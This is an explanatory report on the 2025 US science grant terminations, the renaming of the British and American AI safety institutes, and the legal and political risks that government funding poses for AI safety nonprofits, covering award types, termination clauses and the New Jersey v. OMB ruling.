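# The 2025 US grant terminations, the renaming of the AI safety institutes, and the political risk of government funding for AI safety nonprofits

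## How does government money reach an AI safety nonprofit?

In 2025 the US government cancelled thousands of research grants, saying that many no longer fitted the funding agency's priorities. That year the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems, both dropped the word "safety" from their names. These events matter to AI safety nonprofits, which are independent charities and research organisations that mainly work to reduce serious harm from AI systems. Most rely mainly on private donations, but some take public money or hope to. Those that take it face political risk, which is the chance of losing money because a government's priorities changed rather than because the nonprofit did poor work.

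### The funders and the two institutes

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress created in 1950, is the main US funder of basic research outside medicine. It runs no laboratories of its own, and its money goes to about 3,000 universities, school systems, companies and other research organisations, according to NSF's *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards and houses the American AI institute. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, prepares the President's budget request and writes the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide rules for federal grants. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is the ministry for research and technology policy. The British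 AI institute is a research organisation within that department, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*.

Britain and the United States both founded their AI safety institutes in 2023. Chatbots such as ChatGPT had shown how fast AI was improving, but governments had little means of judging the systems themselves, and the companies that built the leading models ran most of the tests on them. British ministers formed a Foundation Model Taskforce in April and built the AI Safety Institute on it that November, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes it as the first government-backed body of its kind and the model for later ones in the United States, Japan, Canada and elsewhere. The Biden administration announced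 the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in the week of the summit.

The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and "UK AISI" abbreviates both names. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

### Grants, cooperative agreements, contracts and subawards

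US law sorts federal awards by what the government wants from them. The distinctions come from a 1978 statute and are now in Title 31 of the U.S. Code (2021). Under a grant, an agency gives an organisation money for a public purpose that Congress has authorised, then largely leaves the organisation to do the work. A cooperative agreement has the same purpose, but the agency expects "substantial involvement" in the project. In research, this usually means that a federal employee is "actively assisting, guiding, coordinating, or participating", according to the Energy Department's guidance, OSTI's *Grants/Contracts Differences*.

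Under a contract, the government buys a good or service for its own direct benefit, and the researcher must deliver it in exchange for payment, according to Cal State Fullerton's *Federal Funding*. An agency would naturally use a contract if it wanted a nonprofit to test a particular model for dangerous capabilities and hand over the results. It would more likely make a grant to support the science of such tests in general.

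A nonprofit can also receive government money through a university, which wins the grant and passes part of it on as a subaward, often because the nonprofit has a skill that the university team lacks. NSF's *Grant General Conditions (GC-1)* (2026) requires the university to monitor how the nonprofit spends the money and to include NSF's applicable terms in the subaward. A subaward spares a small organisation some dealings with the government, but it also makes the organisation dependent on a grant that the university holds. If NSF ends that grant, the subaward loses its source of funding, and NSF's procedure for reviewing terminations is for the grant's recipient, which is the university.

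In Britain the process is simpler, and UK AISI signs a grant funding agreement with each recipient. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project to academic institutions and nonprofits in Britain and abroad. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the institute pays recipients monthly in arrears when they submit milestone reports, and makes a single advance payment only in exceptional circumstances. A charity without reserves would struggle to meet its payroll on those terms. An earlier programme, described in the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each for work on protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI failures.

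UK AISI's largest programme of this kind is the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems follow human intent and stay under human control. Its grantees include LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The grant supports Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, advanced 101 to the full application stage and funded 60. Teams at Yale, MIT and Stanford also won grants, so a nonprofit that applies to such a fund competes with well-staffed universities.

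The institute's announcement gives no separate figure for LawZero. Grants in the round ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, and averaged about £450,000 (£27 million across 60 projects). AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists cloud computing credits and help from expert researchers as forms of support, along with cash for salaries and research costs. A British government body runs the fund, but British taxpayers don't provide all of the money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, private foundations, and the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia.

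None of this applies to the unpaid partnerships that many AI organisations have with the two institutes. In 2024 US AISI formed a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits to work on testing methods, and signed research agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models. CAISI inherited that role. Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*, described it as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research. Consortium members supply their own staff time, so a nonprofit that loses its seat loses access and perhaps some standing, but no salaries depend on it. A press release about a "partnership" with a government institute is therefore not evidence that the partner receives public money.

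### The life of a grant

Suppose NSF awards an AI safety nonprofit a $900,000 research grant in December 2024, paid in three yearly instalments of $300,000. Political decisions can affect that grant at six points: the budget, the call for proposals, the selection, the award terms, a termination and the renewal.

Congress appropriates money for NSF each year. If it misses the deadline, it passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that the current one passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and that it keeps agencies' funding at fiscal 2026 levels through 11 December 2026. The nonprofit's last instalment is due that month, so NSF staff would have to plan it without knowing their budget for the rest of the year.

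**The call.** Within the limits that Congress sets by statute, an agency designs its own programmes and publishes calls describing the research it wants. An organisation has little to apply for if no call covers its subject. In August 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14332 told every agency to name a senior political appointee to review grants both when the agency announces an opportunity and when it makes the award, as Government Executive (2025) reported. OMB proposed in May 2026 to go further by requiring that each programme's goals be "aligned with administration policies and priorities", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026).

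A funder can also let a planned funding round lapse. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round of the Alignment Project (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026), and UK AISI said that applications would open that summer. The project's page now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though UK AISI staff expect to run further academic grant programmes. The page gives no reason, and the cause may have nothing to do with politics, but either way the effect is the same on the budget of a nonprofit that had planned on the second round.

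Applicants have 90 days to prepare a proposal, followed by six months of review and 30 days of processing, according to a timeline from NSF (2023). Outside scientists assess the proposal by post, in a panel, or both. An NSF programme officer weighs their reports and recommends whether to fund the proposal, and a division director must agree. The grants office then reviews the business, financial and policy implications and may decline a proposal that the scientists and programme officer wanted to fund. For fiscal year 2024, NSF expected to evaluate more than 46,500 proposals and make about 12,900 awards, a little over one in four.

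Peer reviewers' recommendations were advisory long before 2025, so an agency can turn down a well-reviewed project without breaking its own procedure. The executive order changed who looks at those recommendations and what they look for. Under OMB's proposed rule, appointees would check that discretionary awards "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where that test applies. Vergano (2026) wrote in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* that the change would make the review of research grants opaque. The proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026).

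Congress used the September 2026 continuing resolution to stop OMB from completing the rule before 11 December. In mid-November, it had not yet decided whether to extend the block, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned* (2026). Agencies have been rewriting their own procedures to match the executive order, which is separate from the rule. Under NSF's draft of a new applicant guide, senior leadership would review funding recommendations, according to Cobb's *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (2026).

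**The award terms.** The award letter, which NSF calls an award notice, puts into force the budget, the proposal, the call and NSF's general conditions. Most importantly, it allows the nonprofit to commit and spend money on the project, up to the amount in the notice, at any time in the award period. In a standard grant, NSF agrees to a fixed level of support for the whole period, but in a continuing grant, like the one in the example, it agrees to support an initial period, usually a year, and states that it intends to pay for the rest. In December 2024 the nonprofit therefore has $300,000 that it can commit and $600,000 that it can reasonably expect.

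Grantees have some reason to expect the later instalments. Under *Chapter VI*, the award chapter of NSF's guide, these instalments have high priority and normally do not compete with new proposals. They depend on satisfactory progress, an approved annual report and the availability of funds. NSF may also cut them to adjust to the general level of funding for a field, or to "major new opportunities" in it. Programme staff must justify a cut in writing and managers must approve it. NSF describes such reductions as rare "in the absence of major unanticipated fiscal year constraints", so its assurance does not cover a major unexpected budget cut.

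The terms can change while the grant is running, because NSF attaches its latest conditions to every funding amendment as well as to new grants. NSF's *Award Terms and Conditions* lists versions from October 2024, May 2025, May 2026 and July 2026. The nonprofit would start under the October 2024 version, then move to the May 2025 version with its second instalment and the July 2026 version with its third. To refuse new terms, it would have to give up the money that comes with them.

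Some of those conditions cover all of the recipient's programmes, including those that private donors pay for. By accepting an award under the July 2026 version, a recipient certifies that it runs no programmes that promote diversity, equity and inclusion "in violation of Federal anti-discrimination laws", and that it takes part in no "discriminatory prohibited boycott". NSF reserves the right to end the award and recover all the funds if the recipient breaks these conditions.

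Other agencies have used award terms in the same way. Executive Order 14332 instructed them to add termination for convenience to their discretionary grants, according to Inside Government Contracts' *White House Issues Executive Order Focused on Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025). Termination for convenience lets a funder end an award even if the recipient is not at fault. The instruction also covered existing grants, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) highlighted as significant for organisations that already held awards. According to the University of Maine's *NASA Updates Grant & Cooperative Agreement Terms and Conditions (GCAT)* (2026), NASA revised its terms in January 2026 to carry out the order and can now suspend or end an award that no longer advances its programme goals or priorities or, for certain awards, the national interest.

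**Spending and termination.** NSF normally pays out a $300,000 award over time rather than all at once. Most of its awards reimburse costs, and the recipient requests payments electronically as it needs them. Each year the lead researcher must submit a progress report at least 90 days before the budget period ends, and a late report delays the next instalment. This arrangement protects the taxpayer, but it also prevents the nonprofit from building up a reserve from the grant. If payments stop, the nonprofit still has to pay its staff and rent.

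NSF can terminate an award if the recipient breaks its terms, if both sides agree to end the work, or if NSF decides that the award no longer serves its priorities. The clause allowing the last of these became the centre of the 2025 disputes. NSF normally tells the recipient what is wrong first and gives it a chance to fix the problem, but it can terminate without notice when it believes this is reasonable to protect the government's interests. NSF pays costs that arise after the termination date only if the termination notice authorises them or if, in NSF's own opinion, the recipient could not reasonably avoid them. The recipient has 30 days to request a review by NSF's own grants division, and the termination stays in effect in the meantime.

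If the grant runs its full course, it ends in December 2027. The nonprofit may extend the end date once, by up to 12 months, to finish the original work with money it already has. NSF can approve a further extension in exceptional circumstances, and in unusual ones it may add a small supplement and up to six months to complete the original work. Support for a new stage of the research normally requires a renewal, which is a new award with a new proposal, a new review and whatever terms are then in force. Leftover money generally cannot move from the old award to the new one. Refusing a renewal is the easiest way for a government to stop funding a field, because it made no commitment beyond the third year in the original award letter.

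## Which science grants were cancelled in 2025, and how were they chosen?

Between 18 April and late May 2025, NSF terminated more than 1,700 research and education grants, nearly half of them in science education. NSF picked many of the early ones by searching for subjects that the Trump administration opposed, such as diversity and misinformation. It later cancelled or suspended grants in bulk at Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), largely regardless of subject. Computer science lost a fairly small share, and AI safety research seems to have lost very little.

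### From executive order to mass termination

On 20 January 2025, President Trump told agencies to end "equity-related" grants within 60 days, as far as the law allowed (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Provisional Class Certification*, 2025). The administration also tried to freeze payments on existing National Science Foundation (NSF) awards, but a court lifted the freeze with a temporary order. In February, NSF reviewed awards containing words related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) (Miller and Zimmer, *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*, 2025). Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had already listed 3,483 "questionable projects" in October 2024, which his investigators described as promoting either DEI or "advanced neo-Marxist class warfare propaganda".

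Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Trump created in January, came to NSF in mid-April. Six people said they arrived on 14 April, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*. The American Association of Physics Teachers' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), from a later lawsuit by scientific societies against NSF, gives the date as 18 April. The earlier date fits better with press reports on 16 April that DOGE had already frozen all new research grants.

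DOGE told NSF staff to terminate current grants and stop awarding new ones, according to *NSF Terminates Grants and Dismantles Advisory Committees* (2025), a notice from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. DOGE's role in choosing individual grants is less clear. Several people told Nextgov/FCW that DOGE was the driving force, but one was relying on rumour and the timing of DOGE's arrival, and NSF declined to comment.

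On 18 April, NSF published a statement of new priorities and began sending termination notices. Nextgov/FCW obtained a spreadsheet listing around 430 cancelled grants worth about $328 million. According to the staff union, the NSF officers who managed the grants could not see how the process worked.

Sethuraman Panchanathan, who had signed the statement as NSF's director, resigned on 24 April. Trump had nominated him during his first term. NSF sent 651 more notices the next day, by the count Thimons (2025) published in *Tidy Tuesday*, and further waves on 2, 9 and 15 May. By 21 May, NSF's website listed 1,752 terminated grants worth $1.4 billion, according to *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025), a report by COSSA, an association of social science organisations. NSF's annual budget is about $9 billion.

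### What the new priorities allowed and excluded

Congress requires NSF to judge proposals on their intellectual merit and their "broader impacts", meaning their benefits to society. NSF (2025) kept both tests but narrowed what could count towards the second. Efforts to bring more people into science now had to "create opportunities for all Americans everywhere". Research whose impact was limited to people of a particular race or sex, or with another legally protected characteristic, no longer fitted the agency's priorities. These changes applied to existing awards as well as future ones.

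NSF still let scientists study a particular group if the research question required it, as in work on human physiology or on technology for people with disabilities. Outreach could still focus on poorer students, certain regions or people early in their careers, as long as it did not indirectly favour a protected group. NSF also promised to keep running the programmes for underrepresented groups that Congress had written into law. But the societies that sued alleged that it had cancelled grants for about two-thirds of the alliances in one of these programmes, the Louis Stokes Alliances for Minority Participation.

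Under a separate rule, NSF said it would not support work "with the goal of combating" misinformation or disinformation if that work could be used to infringe Americans' speech rights. It listed DEI, misinformation and environmental justice as examples of subjects on which it had ended awards. By contrast, NSF named AI first among the administration priorities on which it would continue to focus.

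The termination notices gave little explanation. In one that took effect on 2 May, NSF (2025) told a recipient in the Louis Stokes programme that it had "carefully and individually reviewed" each award and that some were "not in alignment with current NSF priorities". It did not say why this award was one of them. It cited the clause in its grant conditions that covers awards that no longer serve agency priorities, and called the decision final. Other recipients received almost identical text, and in some batches "priorities" was misspelled in the same way. NSF refused to hear appeals, reasoning that there was nothing to dispute because it had accused nobody of misconduct or of breaking the grant terms.

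Recipients had 30 days to send NSF an itemised account of their costs. The American Association of Physics Teachers, a nonprofit, lost two grants of its own and a subaward under a third, together worth about $1.7 million. It expected to lay off two employees, and used its own money to pay their salaries in the meantime and to run a workshop it had already advertised.

### Why the published totals differ

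Published totals for NSF's terminations range from about 1,000 to almost 2,000 grants, and from about $600 million to $1.4 billion. They differ mostly because of when the grants were counted and whether the value includes money recipients had already spent.

The lowest total, 1,043 grants and about $616 million, is the sum of the table in *NSF Summary* by Grant Witness, a largely volunteer project that tracks cancelled grants. The table lists terminations by directorate, the largest unit within NSF. It is an early snapshot, and nearly matches Thimons' analysis of the project's data from early May, which covered 1,041 grants that NSF had cancelled from 18 to 25 April. The computer science figures are identical in both, at 85 grants and $44,630,113. Four other directorates also match exactly, and the remaining four differ by one grant each. The dollar figures are the sums NSF had committed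 to each grant, according to TidyTuesday's *National Science Foundation Grant Terminations under the Trump Administration* (2025), so they include money already spent.

The courts' figure of approximately 1,600 grants worth more than $1 billion comes from the lawsuit by the physics teachers and other societies. The judge in *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) adopted it because NSF did not dispute it at that stage. The plaintiffs based the 1,600 on NSF's list and the volunteers' list. For the $1 billion, they cited press reports from early May, when the count was still below 1,400. The figure is therefore a rounded estimate, although Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026) reports that it was still in use in March 2026.

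Court-ordered reinstatements do not explain why 1,600 is lower than NSF's own count, because the plaintiffs filed their complaint on 18 June, before a court ordered NSF on 23 June to restore grants to University of California researchers. NSF's list had shrunk slightly, from 1,752 grants on 21 May to nearly 1,700 on 5 June.

Reinstatements affect the later totals. By 30 June, NSF was restoring 114 awards under the California order. By 29 August, Grant Witness listed 1,552 NSF grants as cancelled and another 417 as possibly reinstated, according to Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (2025). In total, NSF had cancelled or suspended 1,969 grants at some point, including those it suspended at UCLA that summer. NSF's own list does not cover this period because the agency has not updated it since June 2025, according to Ross's *New Grant Disruptions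 at NSF* (2026).

The August figure for lost funding was about $860 million, much lower than NSF's $1.4 billion. This is partly because Grant Witness' *Methods* defines lost funding as the amount committed to a grant minus the amount paid out, and counts only grants that are still terminated. The loss was $693 million in March 2026, according to Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026). It rose to $762 million in June, when the project began calculating the unspent amount as of the date a grant was first disrupted, as Scott (2026) explained in *NSF grant data update*.

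DOGE, too, probably counted only unspent money. It announced 402 cancelled grants worth $233 million on 18 April and 701 worth $203 million a week later, a total of $436 million. That is less than the $613 million NSF had committed to the 1,041 grants in the volunteers' data for the same period. DOGE also described the $233 million as savings.

All of these totals count awards, which outnumbered projects. When several universities work together, NSF may give each its own grant for the same project. The 1,041 grants from April had only 787 different titles.

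### Which fields lost the most

The table below covers the terminations of 18 to 25 April. The last column gives Thimons's calculation of the share of each directorate's cancelled grants that were on Senator Cruz's list. The other figures are from Grant Witness.

| Directorate | Grants | Value ($ million) | Share of all grants cut | On Cruz's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM Education | 417 | 322.7 | 40% | 46% |
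| Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences | 266 | 77.6 | 26% | 41% |
| Engineering | 94 | 33.5 | 9% | 52% |
| Computer and Information Science and Engineering | 85 | 44.6 | 8% | 34% |
| Geosciences | 52 | 36.5 | 5% | 49% |
| Biological Sciences | 46 | 28.0 | 4% | 82% |
| Technology, Innovation and Partnerships | 46 | 62.2 | 4% | 20% |
| Mathematical and Physical Sciences | 30 | 6.4 | 3% | 57% |
| Office of the Director | 7 | 4.9 | 1% | 43% |

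Education's share grew in the following weeks. NSF's list of 21 May included 839 education grants worth $888 million, 48% of the grants listed and 65% of the money, according to COSSA. The social sciences had lost 320 grants by then, but these were worth only $91 million. Zhang (2025), in *Funding Cuts Hit STEM Career Pipelines*, also reported the loss of 65 CAREER awards, NSF's most prestigious grants for early-career researchers, and of 15 sites that paid undergraduates to do summer research.

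The 1,752 terminated grants on NSF's list were, by a rough estimate, about 5% of its active awards. NSF made about 11,380 awards a year in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). The grants cancelled in April had a median start date of August 2023 and a median planned end date of April 2026, so three years is a reasonable guess for the length of an award. That implies roughly 34,000 active awards. If awards last four years on average, the share terminated is closer to 4%.

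The AAU figure covers the whole agency, so it doesn't give a separate rate for computer science. *An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution* (Tarar, Zhou and Elzamzami, 2025) covers 1,986 terminations in a later version of the Grant Witness data. Education, the social sciences and the director's office accounted for 57% of these terminations but a smaller share of NSF's portfolio, so their combined termination rate was above average. The combined rate for the other directorates, which include computer science, was below average.

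NSF also gave out fewer new awards in fiscal 2025, about 8,650, which is some 2,700 below its recent average. That shortfall is larger than the number of terminations.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, made cuts on a similar scale. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* counted more than 3,800 grants that the two agencies terminated or froze that year, with about $3 billion unspent. The largest NIH loss was $77 million for a cancer centre at Northwestern University, and the largest NSF loss was $9 million for the hub of a programme to diversify the scientific workforce. Grant Witness' *NIH Report for Week of Mar 16, 2026* (2026) put NIH's remaining loss at about $518 million, which was less than NSF's at the time. Across the whole government, DOGE's website claimed more than 11,000 terminated grants by 22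 June 2025.

### Choosing grants by subject

NSF has said little about how it selected grants. Brian Stone, the chief of staff who took over the director's duties, said in a court declaration that the agency had identified them using "keyword searches and analytics". The judge in the California case found "equity" or "equitable" in 238 of the titles on NSF's list, "community" in 111, "diversity" or "diverse" in 103 and "gender" in 58. "Underrepresented", "justice" and "inclusion" each appeared in about 50. Together, these terms account for at most 651 of the nearly 1,700 grants, so NSF must have searched more than titles for them or also used other criteria.

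The agency also told applicants that there was "not a list of words" to avoid. This advice was about new proposals and Stone was describing existing grants, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other. But an applicant who knew about the keyword searches would still have good reason to choose words carefully.

Cruz's list overlapped with the cuts but did not determine them. Of the 1,041 grants that NSF cancelled in April, 469 were on the list. These were about 13% of the 3,483 projects Cruz had named, although some of the others had probably ended by then. Thimons concludes that NSF went further than Cruz had asked. NSF could have cancelled the other 572 grants without deciding to exceed his list, because a new keyword search would turn up different grants.

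Selection by keyword also produces mistakes. Democrats on the House science committee found that Cruz's report had treated scientific terms such as "biodiversity" as references to DEI. Zhang describes a cancelled grant that introduced undergraduates to the semiconductor industry. The grant's link to DEI was a line about building diversity and inclusion into its activities, from recruitment to course design. NSF has long asked applicants to describe the broader impacts of their work, and Congress lists wider participation by women and minorities among those impacts. Many proposals on unrelated subjects therefore contain such language.

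Using their own keywords, Tarar and colleagues classified 68% of the terminated grants as focused on DEI, including 81% of those in education and 57% of those in computer science. They did not establish why NSF ended any particular grant, and a keyword test will mark some grants that mention diversity only in passing. Even so, almost a third of the terminated grants had no obvious connection to DEI.

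Other agencies disclosed more about their methods. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency said the process there began with grant titles and project descriptions. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds history, literature and similar fields, used spreadsheets to rate each grant's connection to the President's orders on equity as high, medium, low or none.

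The evidence that DOGE used ChatGPT to choose grants also concerns the NEH. Two former DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, testified under oath in a lawsuit over the NEH cuts that they used ChatGPT and DEI keywords, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the NEH terminations unlawful and found that DOGE staff had no authority to make them. Stone's word "analytics" could refer to a language model, but it could equally mean a simple count of search terms, and the NEH testimony does not establish what happened at NSF.

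### Choosing grants by university

In May 2025 NSF terminated nearly 200 awards at Harvard as part of a wider cancellation of the university's federal grants, according to *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025), an update from the American Educational Research Association. The terminated projects included research on supernovae, quantum optics and miniature chemical computers, which a search for DEI terms would probably not have singled out.

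NSF then suspended a long list of UCLA's grants on 30 July. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduces the suspension letter in its *Order Re National Science Foundation's Suspension of Grants* (2025). NSF again wrote that the awards no longer served its priorities, but the reasons it gave were about the university. It accused UCLA of racial discrimination in admissions and of failing to provide a research environment "free of antisemitism and bias". A second letter two days later added a complaint about transgender athletes. The suspended projects included studies of extreme heat and an effort to bring more military veterans into science.

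At the hearing, NSF's lawyer acknowledged that the agency had not examined how each researcher depended on the money. At most, it had looked through the research topics and spared some grants of critical importance to the public. The court ruled on 12 August that the suspensions amounted to terminations and violated its June order. Science (2025) reported that NSF reinstated the grants immediately. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld the June order only in part.

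These decisions sharply changed the pattern in the physical sciences. NSF's directorate for mathematics and the physical sciences had only 30 terminations in April, but 196 of its grants had been affected by 29 August. According to Physics Today, 46 of those were in physics and astronomy, and 36 of the 46 were at Harvard or UCLA.

NSF used a similar approach in April 2026, when it suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, over an alleged failure to disclose foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. NSF had terminated two of the 18 grants in 2025 and then restored them under the court order. Ross sees the suspensions as a new strategy against a university system whose staff had beaten NSF in court. The grants' wide range of topics supports that reading, but NSF's stated reason was disclosure.

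An AI safety nonprofit with a subaward under a Harvard or UCLA grant could have lost that money because of a dispute over admissions or campus protests that had nothing to do with the nonprofit.

### Cancelled research on AI

The clearest AI case is Casey Fiesler's. On the evening of 18 April, Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, learned that NSF was ending one of her three grants. It funded her work on AI literacy, or teaching people to understand and use AI, and had more than a year left. "This is the one that I thought was totally safe," she told Miller and Zimmer. NSF gave her no specific reason. Fiesler suspected that the word "misinformation" in the project's abstract was to blame, which would fit with what Stone later said about keyword searches.

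The first batch also included grants for detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) and for advancing AI more generally. Nextgov/FCW found nearly two dozen cancelled projects on disinformation, election security, the protection of cyber-physical systems (machinery under computer control) and CyberCorps, a scholarship programme for cybersecurity students. Deepfake detection comes closest to AI safety, since it deals with a harmful use of AI. NSF treated work against disinformation as a threat to free speech, and this reason for cancelling the deepfake grants had little to do with AI.

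None of the cancelled projects that reporters, courts or scientific societies have described was about aligning AI systems with human intentions, keeping them under human control, or making them robust against errors and attacks. The 85 computer science awards, or the grants that Harvard and UCLA lost, may include some work of this kind. Even if all 85 were safety grants, which is very unlikely, they would make up only 7% of the money in the April cuts. NSF's statement of priorities did not mention AI safety.

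Research on fairness in AI was more at risk. A proposal to study whether a hiring system treats men and women equally would naturally use words such as "gender" and "equity", which were both common in the titles of cancelled grants. The researchers could argue that comparing the two groups was intrinsic to the research question, which NSF's statement allowed, but they would have had no chance to do so before the termination, and NSF was not accepting appeals afterwards. A proposal to study whether the same system can be tricked with altered documents would be much less likely to contain those words, unless the researchers had added a paragraph on recruiting students from underrepresented groups.

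## What power lets an agency end a grant it has already awarded?

Agencies based most of their 2025 research grant terminations on one clause of the Uniform Guidance, OMB's rules for federal grants. The clause lets an agency end an award that no longer serves "the program goals or agency priorities". The Trump administration took "agency priorities" to mean its own current priorities. In July 2026, Indira Talwani (2026), a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled in *State of New Jersey v. United States Office of Management and Budget* that an agency cannot use the clause to enforce priorities it adopted after making the award. OMB has proposed new wording that would give agencies that power, but Congress has barred it from finishing the rule before 11 December 2026.

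### The clause and its missing date

OMB added the clause in 2020, during Trump's first term. Most of that year's changes to the grant rules took effect in November, but this one took effect on 13 August, the day it was published, under OMB's *Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2020). The original wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 200.340 Termination* (2023), allowed an agency, as far as the law permitted, to end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities".

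OMB revised the clause in April 2024, under President Biden, and that version is still in force. The current text, *§ 200.340 Termination* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of the rules), keeps the condition about goals and priorities but now requires an agency to act "pursuant to the terms and conditions of the Federal award". Under the next paragraph of the rules, agencies "must" now put all the termination provisions in each award's terms, whereas the 2020 version said only that they "should" spell them out. An agency that left the agency-priorities clause out of a grant agreement would therefore have trouble using it later.

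To "effectuate" a goal means to carry it out. "Program goals" are the aims of a funding programme, while "agency priorities" can cover anything the agency as a whole wants to achieve. Because of the "or", an award can fail on either count. The clause gives the same power to a "pass-through entity", such as a university that hands part of its grant to a nonprofit. Neither version sets a date for judging the goals and priorities, and the legal dispute is about that date.

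Suppose the nonprofit from the earlier example won its $900,000 grant under a 2024 NSF call for research on testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour. A new NSF director then decides that the agency's AI money should go to robotics. If the clause refers to priorities at the time of the award, NSF has no ground for termination, because the project still does what NSF chose it to do. NSF could invoke the clause only if, for example, early results showed that the testing method couldn't work. If the clause refers to current priorities, the director's decision is enough, however well the research is going.

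### The executive orders of early 2025

In early 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end grants, but his executive orders gave them no new legal power to do so. On 20 January, alongside his order against "equity-related" grants, he told agencies to make sure grant money did not promote "gender ideology". On 26 February he told agency heads to review existing grants within 30 days, in consultation with their DOGE teams, and to terminate or change them where this would cut spending or advance the administration's policies. His order of 28 April covered money for "sanctuary jurisdictions", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement.

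The February order applied only where termination was "consistent with applicable law", so agencies had to find a ground in the existing rules. The Uniform Guidance let them end a grant if the recipient broke its terms, agreed to stop, or dropped part of the project and the rest could not achieve its purpose. None of these grounds covered a grantee that was doing the work and wanted to continue. That left only the agency-priorities clause, which agencies could use against such a grantee only if "agency priorities" meant the new administration's priorities.

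The termination letters that Talwani quotes show agencies using it that way. The Environmental Protection Agency told a recipient in Arizona that it was "asserting its right" under the section of the rules that contains the clause. The Fish and Wildlife Service wrote to a recipient in California that an award no longer served its priorities. The Department of Homeland Security openly gave its change of policy as the reason. It told a recipient in Illinois that its "previous agency priorities" had been to pay for shelter, food and medical care for people released from its short-term holding facilities, and that support for "illegal aliens" was not consistent with its current ones. NSF's letters, which referred to "current NSF priorities", depended on the same reading.

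### New Jersey v. OMB

Twenty states, the District of Columbia and the governors of Pennsylvania, Kansas and Kentucky brought the case on 24 June 2025 against OMB and eleven grant-making agencies, including NSF and the Commerce Department, which houses the American AI institute. They asked for a declaration, a court's formal statement of what the law means. They did not ask for money or for the return of any terminated grant.

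The states asked Talwani to declare that an agency could not use the clause to override Congress's own decision to fund something, to terminate an award whose terms did not include the clause, or to terminate an award because of priorities the agency adopted after making it. The government accepted the first two limits, though it disputed whether the 2020 rules had required agencies to write the clause into each award. The main question left was whether priorities adopted after an award could justify ending it.

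The government argued that the court could not hear the case because federal courts decide only real disputes, and the states were complaining about terminations that might never happen. Judge Talwani noted that the states had at least 1,180 active grants, worth about $5.4 billion. The President had ordered agencies to keep cutting, and they had kept terminating the states' grants after the suit began, including one on 10 September 2025. She could not tell which grants would be terminated next, but she thought it substantially likely that some would be.

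The government also argued that the states' injuries didn't match their claim, because the injuries came from terminations and the claim concerned the meaning of a rule. Under the Tucker Act, disputes over past terminations go to the Court of Federal Claims, and Talwani agreed that she could not hear those. But in a 2025 case about NIH grants, the Supreme Court had allowed district courts to review the guidance behind terminations, though not the terminations themselves. The states were challenging future uses of a rule, so their claim could proceed. For the same reason, she rejected the argument that the states were attacking a mere interpretation rather than a final agency action, which courts can review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). She found that the claim was about the regulation itself.

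Talwani found the states' reading of the wording more natural but not certain. If an award "no longer" serves a priority, the priority presumably existed when the award began. "The" before "program goals" suggests a specific set of goals rather than any the agency later adopts. The award is also the subject of the phrase, which implies a problem with the award rather than a change of mind at the agency.

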